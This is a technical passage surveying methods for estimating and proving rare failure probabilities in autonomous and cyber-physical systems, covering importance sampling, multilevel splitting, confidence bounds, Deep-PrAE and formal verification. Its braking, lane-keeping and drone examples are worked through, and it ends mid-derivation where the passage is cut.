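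Kruse and colleagues kept a single distribution over the whole run but restricted its shape. They also used an F-16 model, whose 202 random inputs were the aircraft's initial roll and pitch and the drift of two sensors over time. A normal distribution over 202 inputs has 20,503 separate variances and covariances, and they used mixtures of eight such distributions. They fitted each mixture to about 2,000 selected runs per round, which is far too few to estimate that many values. In their low-rank version, each normal distribution in the mixture can stretch freely along only eight directions and has the same spread in all the others, so about 1,600 numbers describe its shape.

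On a vibrating mechanical system with 200 inputs and a failure probability of p = 9.4 × 10⁻⁴, the low-rank mixture's estimates averaged within 0.4% of the true value, with a spread of 3.1% over 50 trials of 30,000 runs each. Direct sampling would need about 37 times as many runs for the same precision. The baseline, a mixture with unrestricted shapes, gave estimates 99.9% too low.

The F-16 results were much worse. The low-rank mixture's estimates averaged only half the true value of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ and varied widely, though they were still better than the baseline's, which were again 99.9% too low. Each trial took about 69,000 runs, and the same number of direct runs would produce about 42 failures and a relative error of 15%, so direct sampling would have been the better choice. A method can clearly outperform a weak baseline and still do worse than direct sampling, especially when failures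 are only moderately rare.

Diffusion models can represent more complicated distributions. These neural networks generate realistic data by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. According to Kruse and colleagues, earlier work that used diffusion models as proposals gave accurate results in high dimensions but took a lot of computation.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) trhas a diffusion model trained on ordinary runs and steers it towards failures. It replaces the unknown f(x) in the ideal proposal with exp(βS(x)), where S(x) is a learned score that is higher for runs closer to failure and β controls how strongly the score steers the model. The shift from N(0,1) to N(4,1) in the braking example is a simple case, with S(x) = x and β = 4.

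They used the model for falsification and did not estimate p. In one test, they searched for a run in which two neighbouring cars in a line of five came too close together. Their method took 10 to 18 simulations on average to find one, compared with 110 for FReaK, an established falsification tool. This count doesn't include the 4,000 trajectories on which they trained the model, although they could reuse the trained model for other specifications of the same system. On an automatic transmission, FReaK found violations of every specification, while the diffusion method found none for three of them. Estimating p from such a search would also require the density of each generated run, which is easy to calculate for a normal distribution and hard for a steered diffusion model.

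### Applications to driving

Researchers applied importance sampling to driverless cars well before these newer proposals. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) used the cross-entropy method in a simulated highway scenario and reported that it was 2 to 20 times as fast as direct sampling. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres, using only the moments that mattered for safety. If the other vehicles behave normally the rest of the time, most factors in the importance weight equal 1, which limits the weight's variance.

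These speed-ups depend on how rare the crashes were as well as on the method, so they do not measure how much better the later method is. Direct sampling needs ten times as many runs when the crash probability p falls by a factor of ten, while a well-chosen proposal needs only slightly more. The same method therefore gives a larger speed-up on a safer car.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, built this approach into a proposed test for outside assessors, who would not need access to the car's software. They model normal traffic from recorded driving data, make dangerous events more frequent, and reweight the results to get a crash rate. In *Part II* (2026), they applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which had 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate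 of human drivers. Direct sampling would need only about 33,000 simulated miles to estimate that rate with a 10% relative error, compared with about 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver, so this system was not a demanding test of how much the method speeds up testing.

### Multilevel splitting

In multilevel splitting, the engineer divides the path to failure into stages that are each fairly likely. She needs a measure of how close a run is to failing and a series of levels, L₁ to L_K, with failure as the last. A run can't reach a level without first reaching the ones before it. The failure probability is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets out for communication networks:

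p = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L_K | L_K₋₁).

For the one-sided braking system, she could set levels at errors of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. One run in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of those above each level reaches the next. Of the runs above 3.72, 31.7% exceed 4 and crash. The product is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

With 1,000 runs at each of the five stages, or 5,000 in total, the relative error is about 20% if the stages are roughly independent. Direct sampling would need about 830,000 runs for the same precision, 165 times as many.

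At each stage she needs new runs that start from the successful ones. In a simulation that unfolds over time, she saves the simulator's complete state when a run reaches a level, then starts several copies from that state, each with fresh disturbances from the nominal distribution. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) notes that most simulators of communication networks allow this. The braking example has only one random number per run, so it has no intermediate state to save. Instead, she makes small random changes to the successful values, using a procedure that preserves the nominal distribution above the current level.

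The tester can fix the levels in advance or choose them during the test, for example so that a tenth of the runs always advance to the next stage. If the levels are too far apart, all the runs may end before reaching failure. She can avoid this by setting them closer together, but if they are too close, she spends most of her time on copies that add little information.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sharp levels of ordinary splitting with a gradual penalty on safe runs. It also uses the gradient of the safety measure, which shows how to change a run to bring it closer to failure. In a simulated rocket landing with 100 random wind inputs and a failure probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, the method's mean squared error was about a hundredth of direct sampling's with the same number of simulations, and ordinary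 splitting's was about a thirtieth. But on a simpler task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the failure region had a very irregular shape and ordinary splitting had more than twice the error of direct sampling.

### Deriving closeness to failure from a formal model

The measure of closeness used in splitting is called an importance function. For two cars it might be the distance between them, but for a system with many interacting components a good choice is less obvious. If the engineer has a formal model, a program can derive an importance function from it. The program starts from the failure states and works backwards through the model's transitions, counting the fewest steps from each state to a failure. States with fewer steps left have higher importance. Formal verification tools use the same kind of backward search, but here it only guides the sampling, so the engineer can stop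 it early.

*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) shows that counting the steps to failure can mislead when timing matters. In its example, a system has a backup battery and fails if the power goes out during the short time it takes to replace that battery. If only steps are counted, failure appears to be two steps away at the start, because the battery could fail and then the power could go out. But the battery lasts at most 12 time units and the power lasts at least 18. The battery must therefore fail, be replaced and fail again before the power can go out, which makes at least four steps. The paper's method accounts for such constraints in its importance function by tracking the possible values of all the timers during the backward search.

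They tested it on a model of a repairable system with four components that must fail in a particular order, a sequence of seven failures and three repairs. The failure probability is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷. Each method ran for 30 minutes:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Splitting, counting steps only | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
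| Splitting, with timers | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The interval for direct sampling is misleadingly narrow because the 5.4 million runs produced only one failure. At the true failure probability, the expected half-width is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁷. Splitting without timers was therefore no better than direct sampling, while splitting with timers was as precise as direct sampling would be with about 19 times as much simulation. Dengler and colleagues designed the model to show the effect of timing, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. They also note that these intervals rely on a normal approximation that isn't guaranteed to hold for rare events, and they know of no guaranteed interval that is informative here.

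A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026), covers three models with failure probabilities down to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The simulator can now redraw the remaining time on each timer, given how long that timer has already run, so that more copies reach the rare combinations that lead to failure. It can also now stop a run as soon as the backward search shows that too little time remains for a failure. Redrawing helped most in the largest model, which has many different timers, and much less in a model of two queues. Early stopping helped in both models because it left time for more runs.

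### What these methods require

All of these methods need a simulator that can run the system many times under disturbances the engineer chooses. These runs can take a lot of computing time for a driverless car if the simulation includes its full software. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls for importance sampling or splitting in that case, because millions of direct runs would take too long even on a computing cluster.

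These methods also need a known nominal distribution. Importance sampling requires calculating its density, since every weight contains π(x), while splitting with saved states only requires drawing disturbances from it. If the engineer later revises the nominal distribution, she can recalculate the importance weights without repeating the simulations, provided the old proposal still covers the failures well. Reweighting cannot correct an error in the simulator itself.

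Finally, they need a measure of how close each run came to failure. If the braking simulator reported only "crash" or "no crash", the cross-entropy method could not pick the top 10% of runs in its first round. The engineer would have to sample directly until the first crash, which takes about 31,600 runs on average in the one-sided example. Khandait and colleagues had this difficulty with two of the three transmission specifications on which their method failed. Because those two specifications concern which gear is engaged, many different inputs received the same score, and the scores could not guide the search.

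## When accelerated sampling misses a way of failing

The 7,000-fold speed-up in the previous section was for a simplified braking system that crashes only when X ≥ 4. The full system also fails when X ≤ −3.6, and those failures make up five sixths of p. If the engineer tests the full system with the same proposal, N(4,1), she gets a precise estimate that is only one sixth of the true value, and the usual error checks don't reveal the error.

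### A precise estimate of the wrong number

A draw from N(4,1) has a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of falling below −3.6, which is 7.6 standard deviations below the mean. In 10,000 runs she sees about 5,000 crashes, all from large positive errors. Her estimate is close to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of the right tail alone. From the spread of the weighted results, she estimates a standard error of 2%. Her 95% interval therefore runs from about 3.04 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.30 × 10⁻⁵, but the true value is 1.91 × 10⁻⁴.

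The method is still unbiased, because N(4,1) has positive density everywhere. A run at X = −3.6 has a weight of exp(22.4), or about 5.3 billion. If one run in a million landed there, the estimated probability would exceed 5,000. The average over all possible tests is correct because it includes these absurd results, but almost everyone who ran the test would get 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

With the true variance, the formula in the previous section gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ runs with N(4,1) for a 10% relative error on the full system, compared with 524,000 direct runs. But the engineer has to estimate the variance from her own runs, which don't include the ones that contribute nearly all of it.

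Arief and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their theorem covers a system that fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, where X follows N(0,1) and k lies between 0 and 3. The braking system has γ = 4 and k = 0.9. Suppose the tester uses N(γ,1) as the proposal and increases the number of runs only polynomially as γ grows. Then:

- the true relative variance grows exponentially in γ;
- the estimate settles near P(X ≥ γ), which leaves out the other tail;
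- the relative variance calculated from the runs stays small, growing only about as fast as γ.

More runs help very little until there are enough to reach the other tail. Choi and Glynn (2025) studied a similar two-sided problem in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. They found that accuracy improves at first, then stays flat over a long range of sample sizes, and improves again only once runs begin to reach the missed side. Direct sampling can become more accurate than importance sampling during the flat stretch. In the braking example, the importance sampling estimate stays 83% too low until there have been tens of trillions of runs, while direct sampling has a smaller typical error after about 7,500.

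The error from missing a tail depends on the tail's size. If she had started from N(−3.6,1), she would have missed the right tail, but her estimate would have been only 17% too low. Choi and Glynn point out that many applications don't need high accuracy, so a proposal aimed at the more likely side may be good enough.

Variance can be too conservative a criterion. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives conditions under which a tester can safely miss a very rare group of failures. If the lower braking threshold were −6 instead of −3.6, missing that group would lower the estimate by only 0.003%, but a criterion based on the true variance would still require about 10¹⁶ runs. However, the engineer couldn't tell from the data which threshold applied, because the data would look the same with either one.

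### Why adaptive methods have the same problem

The cross-entropy method would give her almost the same proposal, N(4.23,1), because it keeps only the runs with the largest errors and so discards every negative error in the first round.

Sampling can miss a way of failing even when the measure of closeness covers both sides. Owen (2018) gives an example in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, with two independent N(0,1) inputs and a failure whenever the larger one exceeds 6. The two inputs are equally likely to cause a failure. A single normal proposal started at the nominal distribution and, over ten rounds of 1,000 runs, moved towards one input's failures. The estimate was about half the true value.

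A single normal distribution can't cover two distant regions well, but more flexible proposals can miss regions too. In a test with three failure regions, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* found that two competing adaptive methods gave biased estimates. The bias tended to grow with fewer runs and rarer failures, which is when testers most need these methods.

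Multilevel splitting has a related weakness. With the previous section's levels, it would again give 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. If the engineer measured the distance to the nearer threshold instead, runs on both sides could pass the first level. But the later stages only make small changes to copies of successful runs, and a small change can't turn an error of +3 into one of −3. If all the runs on one side are eliminated by chance, the later stages can't recover them. Arief and colleagues note that the accuracy of splitting depends on how well these random changes spread the copies out, and they know of no efficiency proof that takes this into account.

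### What effective sample size can detect

A common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted runs would give the same precision:

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

It equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single run dominates.

This check does catch some bad proposals. Owen estimates the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. When every task was made four times as long on average, 10,000 runs gave an effective sample size of only 4.9, and one run carried 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. With 200,000 runs, the effective sample size rose to about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with direct sampling.

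The effective sample size doesn't reveal the braking error. If the engineer calculates it from the weights of the crashing runs alone, she gets about 1,800 from 10,000 runs, which looks healthy. If she includes the passing runs, she gets only about ten, which looks alarming. But this second figure doesn't depend on which runs failed, so it would be just as low for the one-sided system, where the estimate is accurate.

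Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the estimated variance has a similar flaw. For any tolerance, the estimate will probably pass the variance test within some fixed number of runs, whatever the problem. Some problems need far more runs than that, so passing the test can't be sufficient evidence of accuracy. Their bound on this number is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly as a proof of principle. They also give a practical example in which the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small over a million draws while the actual error is large.

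Chatterjee and Diaconis found that the number of runs an importance-sampling estimate needs is often close to e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal distribution to the one in use. The engineer can't calculate D, because the ideal distribution depends on failures she may not have found.

They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated simulations. This worked well in their examples, but they also describe a case where it fails. Suppose the proposal picks evenly among a million points, while the target distribution puts half of its probability on one of them. Until that point is drawn, all the weights are equal and every check based on them passes. A thousand draws have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

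### What the safeguards cost

Since the engineer can't rely on diagnostics, she can try to choose a proposal that is less likely to miss a way of failing. The table compares several proposals on the full braking system.

| Proposal | Runs for a 10% relative error | Chance that 10,000 runs include no failure below −3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), direct sampling | 524,000 | 20% |
| N(4,1) | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | almost 100% |
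| 90% N(4,1), 10% nominal | 4.4 million | 85% |
| 50% N(4,1), 50% nominal | 874,000 | 45% |
| Heavy-tailed distribution centred on 4 | 165,000 | almost 0% |
| 50% N(4,1), 50% N(−3.6,1) | 634 | almost 0% |

The last row is by far the best, but it requires knowing about both thresholds. Owen writes that a mixture can cover all the regions "that we know of", so the engineer could search for failures from several starting points and give each region she finds its own part of the proposal. Every search takes extra runs, and she can't tell when she has found the last region. If 5% of starting points lead to a particular region, 20 independent searches still have a 36% chance of missing it.

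A heavy-tailed proposal spreads more of its runs far from the centre. The one in the table, a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, puts about one run in 420 below −3.6. The engineer would soon see those failures, but she would lose most of the speed-up, because she would need about a third as many runs as with direct sampling. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* combines heavy tails with an adaptive search. In a test with three failure regions, a lighter-tailed proposal missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The heavy-tailed proposal also needed fewer rounds to approach the failures.

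Drawing a fixed share of the runs from the nominal distribution, as in the previous section, gives a defensive mixture, which Owen traces to Hesterberg in 1995. If a share α of the runs comes from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the nominal distribution, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), whereas sampling from N(4,1) alone gives weights in the billions.

This prevents extremely high variance, but it doesn't make the missed failures easier to find. Only runs drawn from the nominal part of the mixture reach them, and those runs find them at the same rate as direct sampling. With α = 0.9, failures below −3.6 occur about once in 63,000 runs, and each one raises the estimate sharply. Until the first one occurs, the engineer still sees a steady estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. A mixture can also be less efficient than a good proposal alone, because fewer runs go where they are most useful.

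### A confidence bound for weighted runs

The Clopper-Pearson bound applies to counts of failures, so it doesn't work when runs have different weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, by Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, derives a bound for defensive mixtures that holds for any number of runs, without assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

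Let Zᵢ = f(xᵢ)w(xᵢ) be the weighted result of run i, with mean Z̄ and sample variance V over N runs. Let W = 1/(1 − α) be the largest possible weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)W / (3(N − 1)).

The proof divides each result by W to put it between 0 and 1, applies the empirical Bernstein bound, a known inequality for variables in that range, and then multiplies the bound by W. The printed theorem puts the last term under the square root, but the proof gives the version above.

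The middle term covers random variation, as measured from the runs. The last term allows for the runs having missed something and V being too small. Suppose the braking engineer uses α = 0.9 and draws 10,000 runs with no failures below −3.6. Her estimate is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, but her 95% bound is 0.0086, almost all of it from the last term. The bound is valid but not very informative, because it is 45 times the true p.

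With β = 0.05, 7 ln(2/β)/3 is about 8.6. The largest weight is at least 1 because the weights average 1 under the proposal. The last term is therefore at least 8.6/N, even if the proposal is excellent. A claim that p is below 10⁻⁹ would need more than 8.6 billion runs, compared with three billion clean runs under direct sampling. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for an estimate, but the number needed for this certificate is still proportional to one over the target.

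A better formula could reduce the 8.6, but not by much. Suppose a hidden failure region has nominal probability θ, and every run in it has weight W. Each run lands there with probability θ/W, so the engineer needs about 3W/θ runs for a 95% chance of hitting it. Every proposal leaves some region where the weights are about 1 or more. A bound that has to hold for every possible system therefore needs roughly 3/θ runs, the same number that direct sampling needs when it finds no failures.

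For the braking system, the certificate takes more runs than direct sampling. With α = 0.9, she would typically need about 160,000 runs to show that p is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. With 2,995 direct runs, she has a 56% chance of showing it.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on two systems, using better proposals. For each system, they took a set of initial conditions that a simplified model had classified as safe and estimated how often a more realistic simulation would fail from them. They fitted a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to predict which conditions fail, and chose most new test points near the predicted boundary, where the predictions were least certain. They then drew a polytope, a region with flat sides, around the predicted failures and started a share α of the runs inside it.

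The first system was a car with adaptive cruise control following another car. The safe distances and speeds were calculated for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², but the simulated car braked at only 3 m/s². Direct simulation, with 100 million runs, gave a failure probability of 0.00845. The gap between the bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for a binomial bound from direct sampling. Unless V is zero, the faster rate can't last, because the middle term shrinks only as 1/√N and eventually becomes the largest.

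The second system was a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) with a 12-dimensional state. It had to reach a height of 0.92 m within a second and then stay between that height and 1.5 m. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the new bound was 0.0138 and the direct-sampling bound was 0.0143, against a reference value of 0.0137. The predicted failure region left out some of the real failures. The bound remained valid because 85% of the runs came from the nominal distribution and could still reach those failures.

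Both systems fail in around 1% of runs, so these experiments show that the bound can be tight for moderately rare failures but don't test it for failure probabilities near 10⁻⁶ or below. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by DNV, the assurance company that took part in the research, describes α as a balance between searching for failures and representing normal operation. A small α seems sensible when the prediction may be wrong, but it also limits the speed-up.

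### Searching for every kind of failure with Deep-PrAE

To certify a very small p with far fewer runs, the engineer has to rule out failures where the weights are large. A formal proof could do this. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead assume something about the shape of the failure region. Their method, Deep-PrAE, learns a set that contains every failure, searches it for the locally most likely failures, and samples around them.

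These points are called dominating points. If the inputs are independent and each follows N(0,1), a failure a covers another failure x when

a · (x − a) ≥ 0.

Geometrically, x lies beyond the flat surface through a that is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. The dominating points are a minimal set that covers all the failures, and each is the most likely failure in the part it covers. The braking system has two dominating points, at 4 and −3.6.

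A normal proposal centred on a gives a run x the weight exp(−a · x + |a|²/2). If a covers x, a · x is at least |a|², so the weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2). This limit is 0.00034 and 0.0015 for the two braking thresholds. Splitting the runs equally between two proposals at most doubles these limits, so no failing run has a weight above 0.0031. This is why the mixture in the table needs only 634 runs.

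The assumption is monotonicity, which means that if a run fails, every run at least as extreme in every input also fails. For example, if a car crashes when the car ahead brakes at a certain rate on a wet road, it must also crash when that car brakes harder on a wetter road. A passing run therefore shows that every run no more extreme in any input also passes. If runs are plotted as points by their inputs, each passing run rules out failures in the box with opposite corners at the origin and that run's point.

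Deep-PrAE uses these boxes as follows:

1. Collect a first batch of runs with any accelerated method, and record which ones fail.
2. Train a neural network to separate failures from passes.
3. Adjust the network's threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the cleared boxes. Under monotonicity, the remaining set contains every failure.
4. Find the most likely point in this set by optimisation, remove the part it covers, and repeat until nothing remains.
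5. Draw runs from a mixture of normal distributions centred on all the points found, and estimate the probability of the learned set.

The network is built from piecewise-linear functions, so the fourth step can search the whole set systematically by solving a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. The fifth step uses only the network's classifications, so it requires no further simulations of the real system. Because the learned set is larger than the true failure set, the result is an upper bound on p, apart from sampling error.

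The engineer could skip the network and search outside the boxes directly, but the boxes' many corners would produce thousands of unnecessary dominating points. In a test with a driverless car following a human driver, this simpler version found 5,644 dominating points, while Deep-PrAE found 42.

In a two-input test with two dominating points and p as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although their reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds contained the true value, even though its first batch of runs came from the cross-entropy search that had missed a point. The cross-entropy method with two normal distributions also gave good estimates, so a suitable mixture can work even though it offers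 no guarantee.

A longer paper by Arief and colleagues adds a harder case. A failure occurs when the point defined by five inputs is too far from the origin in any direction, so the failure region has infinitely many dominating points. The failure probability p was about 1.18 × 10⁻⁸. Cross-entropy proposals with 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions all underestimated p, although their reported errors were small. Deep-PrAE found 49 to 153 dominating points, depending on the size of the network, and gave valid upper bounds. In another test, on a ten-step random walk, its upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value.

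In the car-following test, the lead car's throttle changed randomly every four seconds for a minute, giving 15 random inputs. According to Arief and colleagues, assessing whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ would take Deep-PrAE 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for direct sampling. Under the bound for defensive mixtures, the same assessment would take at least 860 million runs. Monotonicity accounts for most of this difference, because it means each passing run also shows that a whole region of untested conditions is safe.

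If monotonicity fails, the learned set can leave out failures, and the upper bound may be too low. Suppose the braking software also has a fault that causes a crash when X is between 3.0 and 3.1, which raises p to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴. If the engineer's runs at −3.5 and 3.9 pass and none of her runs lands in the faulty interval, she treats every value between −3.5 and 3.9 as safe. Her upper bound is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, half the true value.

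A single failure inside a cleared box would disprove the assumption, so she can test it with more runs, but those runs can also miss a small faulty region. Arief and colleagues checked the car-following system by plotting crashes for pairs of five of its 15 inputs while holding the other inputs constant. The plots looked monotone, and the researchers describe the system as close to monotone. The driving model in that test was a short set of equations, for which the assumption is fairly plausible. The assumption is harder to justify for a large neural network, which may handle an extreme situation correctly but fail in a milder one.

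## Proving that no failure can occur

Deep-PrAE treats untested conditions as safe because it assumes that failures are monotone. Without this assumption, formal verification can prove that no run fails anywhere in a region of conditions. Unlike direct sampling, it doesn't become harder as failures become rarer, but the computation it requires can grow very steeply with the number of uncertain inputs and the complexity of the model.

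The engineer takes five steps:

1. Write a mathematical model of the system under test and its surroundings, which gives the next state from the current state and the disturbance.
2. Set limits on the starting states and the disturbances, for example a sensor error between −3.5 and 3.5.
3. State the specification in a language the prover accepts.
4. Run the prover, a program that looks for a proof or a violation.
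5. Read the result, which is "proved", a counterexample, or "unknown".

"Proved" means that no behaviour of the model within the limits violates the specification. A counterexample is a specific failing run that the engineer can replay on the real system to check that the failure isn't just an error in the model. "Unknown" means that the prover ran out of time or that its calculations were too rough to decide, so it is not evidence for or against safety.

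A prover should be able to prove the braking system safe for errors between −3.5 and 3.5. If the engineer widens the range to −3.7, the prover should return a counterexample such as −3.65. Sampling from N(4,1) would almost never produce that value, but a prover has to account for every value in the range.

A prover is sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine. It is complete if it always finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless, and a complete prover may take too long to be practical.

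### Reachability

The reachable set contains all the states a system can enter from given starting states under given disturbances. If it contains no failure state, the system is safe. Computing this set exactly is rarely practical, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set. An over-approximation without failure states therefore proves safety. If it contains failure states, the result is "unknown", because those states may lie outside the reachable set.

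Suppose a lane-keeping system corrects a car's distance e from the centre of its lane ten times a second. Each correction removes a tenth of the distance, while wind moves the car by up to 0.02 m:

next e = e − 0.1e + d, with −0.02 ≤ d ≤ 0.02.

The car starts within 0.3 m of the lane's centre and leaves the lane if it gets 0.8 m from the centre. After one step, its largest possible distance from the centre is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.29 m. After two steps it is 0.281 m, and this maximum keeps falling towards 0.2 m, so the car never leaves the lane.

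A crude prover can fail to show that a safe system stays in its lane. Interval arithmetic keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Since e lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and 0.1e between −0.03 and 0.03, it puts e − 0.1e between −0.33 and 0.33. The upper end combines e = 0.3 with 0.1e = −0.03, which can't both be true. With the wind included, the bound is 0.35 m after one step, 0.405 m after two and 0.87 m after eight. The over-approximation now includes states outside the lane, so the prover returns "unknown".

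In this example, writing 0.9e instead of e − 0.1e solves the problem. When many variables interact, tools use shapes that preserve some of the relations between them, such as zonotopes (symmetric shapes with flat sides) and star sets. They can also split the starting set into smaller pieces. A neural network controller makes the problem harder. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) describes a method whose approximation error accumulates from one layer of the network to the next. In a control loop, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so errors can also build up over time.

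### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing the reachable set. It is a function B of the state s that satisfies three conditions:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(s) > 0 for every failure state.
3. Wherever B(s) = 0, B is decreasing over time under every permitted disturbance.

A run could fail only by crossing from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, which the third condition makes impossible. The proof therefore holds for runs of any length.

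For a continuous version of the lane-keeping system, let the distance change at the rate −e + d, with wind of up to 0.2 m/s in either direction. The function B(e) = e² − 0.09 meets all three conditions. It is zero or less within 0.3 m of the centre, and it is at least 0.55 outside the lane. At a distance of exactly 0.3 m, its rate of change is

2e(−e + d) ≤ 2(−0.09 + 0.06) = −0.06,

so B is decreasing there even in the strongest wind.

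The hard part is finding B. One approach is to train a neural network as a candidate and try to prove that it meets the conditions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 12 similar problems, for systems with two to six state variables. The winning tool proved six of the certificates valid and found counterexamples to the other six. A counterexample shows that the certificate is wrong, but the system may still be safe, and another function might prove it.

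### Bounded model checking and a drone mission

In bounded model checking, the engineer writes the first k steps of a run as one logical formula and gives it to a constraint solver. For the lane-keeping system, the formula states that the car starts within 0.3 m of the centre, that every step follows the update rule with a permitted wind, and that the car is at least 0.8 m from the centre at some step. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe a failing run. If it proves that none exist, no failure can occur within k steps. A failure after step k remains possible, and the formula grows with every step added.

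Engineers often use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues used one to check missions flown by a single drone. They kept the drone's mission policy fixed and let the solver choose the surroundings, including obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits, within stated bounds. In a single query, the solver checks whether any permitted surroundings lead to a flight that violates the mission requirements. A counterexample consists of a map and a flight path, while a proof covers every permitted map.

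Sampling could not cover all the possible maps. For example, there are about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to place five identical obstacles in a grid of 20 × 20 × 10 cells. At a million simulations a second, trying them all would take 270 years.

The model that made this exhaustive coverage possible is very simple. The drone moves in discrete steps through a bounded space, its battery runs down, and it passes through a few mission states, including an emergency state from which it can't safely recover. Ul Ain and colleagues do not list wind, sensor noise or the flight-control software among what the model captures. A proof in this model is good evidence that the mission plan is sound, but a real drone could still hit an obstacle that the plan avoids.

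### Neural networks

Most neural network verifiers calculate bounds on the network's output, and split the problem into smaller parts when the bounds are too loose. A small network with one input x shows how this works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification is y ≤ 1.5. The true output is just the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1.

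Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU term between 0 and 1, and therefore y between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the specification, y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation allows both terms to be 1 at once. So the verifier splits the input range at 0. For x between 0 and 1, the second term is always 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same bounds by symmetry, which proves the specification for the whole range.

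This procedure is called branch and bound, and it can also find counterexamples. If the specification were y ≤ 0.9, the verifier would keep halving the undecided pieces until it reached the piece where x is between 0.9375 and 1. There, y is at least 0.9375, so every input in that piece is a counterexample.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. For x between −1 and 1, a straight line lies above each ReLU term:

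ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the specification without splitting. Interval arithmetic can't use this cancellation because it discards the dependence on x. The best tools carry linear bounds like these through the whole network.

Verifiers can split a problem on a neuron as well as on an input. Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input through unchanged, or inactive, with an output of 0. Once every neuron's status is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of statuses. Tran and Xiang note that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. Practical verifiers depend on ruling out most combinations without examining each one.

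### Proofs about the failure probability

Unlike the methods so far, some formal methods can calculate or bound p, the probability of failure. In probabilistic model checking, the model is a set of states with known probabilities of moving between them, and the tool calculates the probability of ever reaching a failure.

Suppose a car's main braking sensor has failed and the car is relying on a backup. In each second, there is a 10% chance that the main sensor restarts and a 10⁻⁵ chance that the backup fails too. Let u be the probability that the backup fails before the main sensor restarts. If neither happens in the first second, the car is back where it began, so

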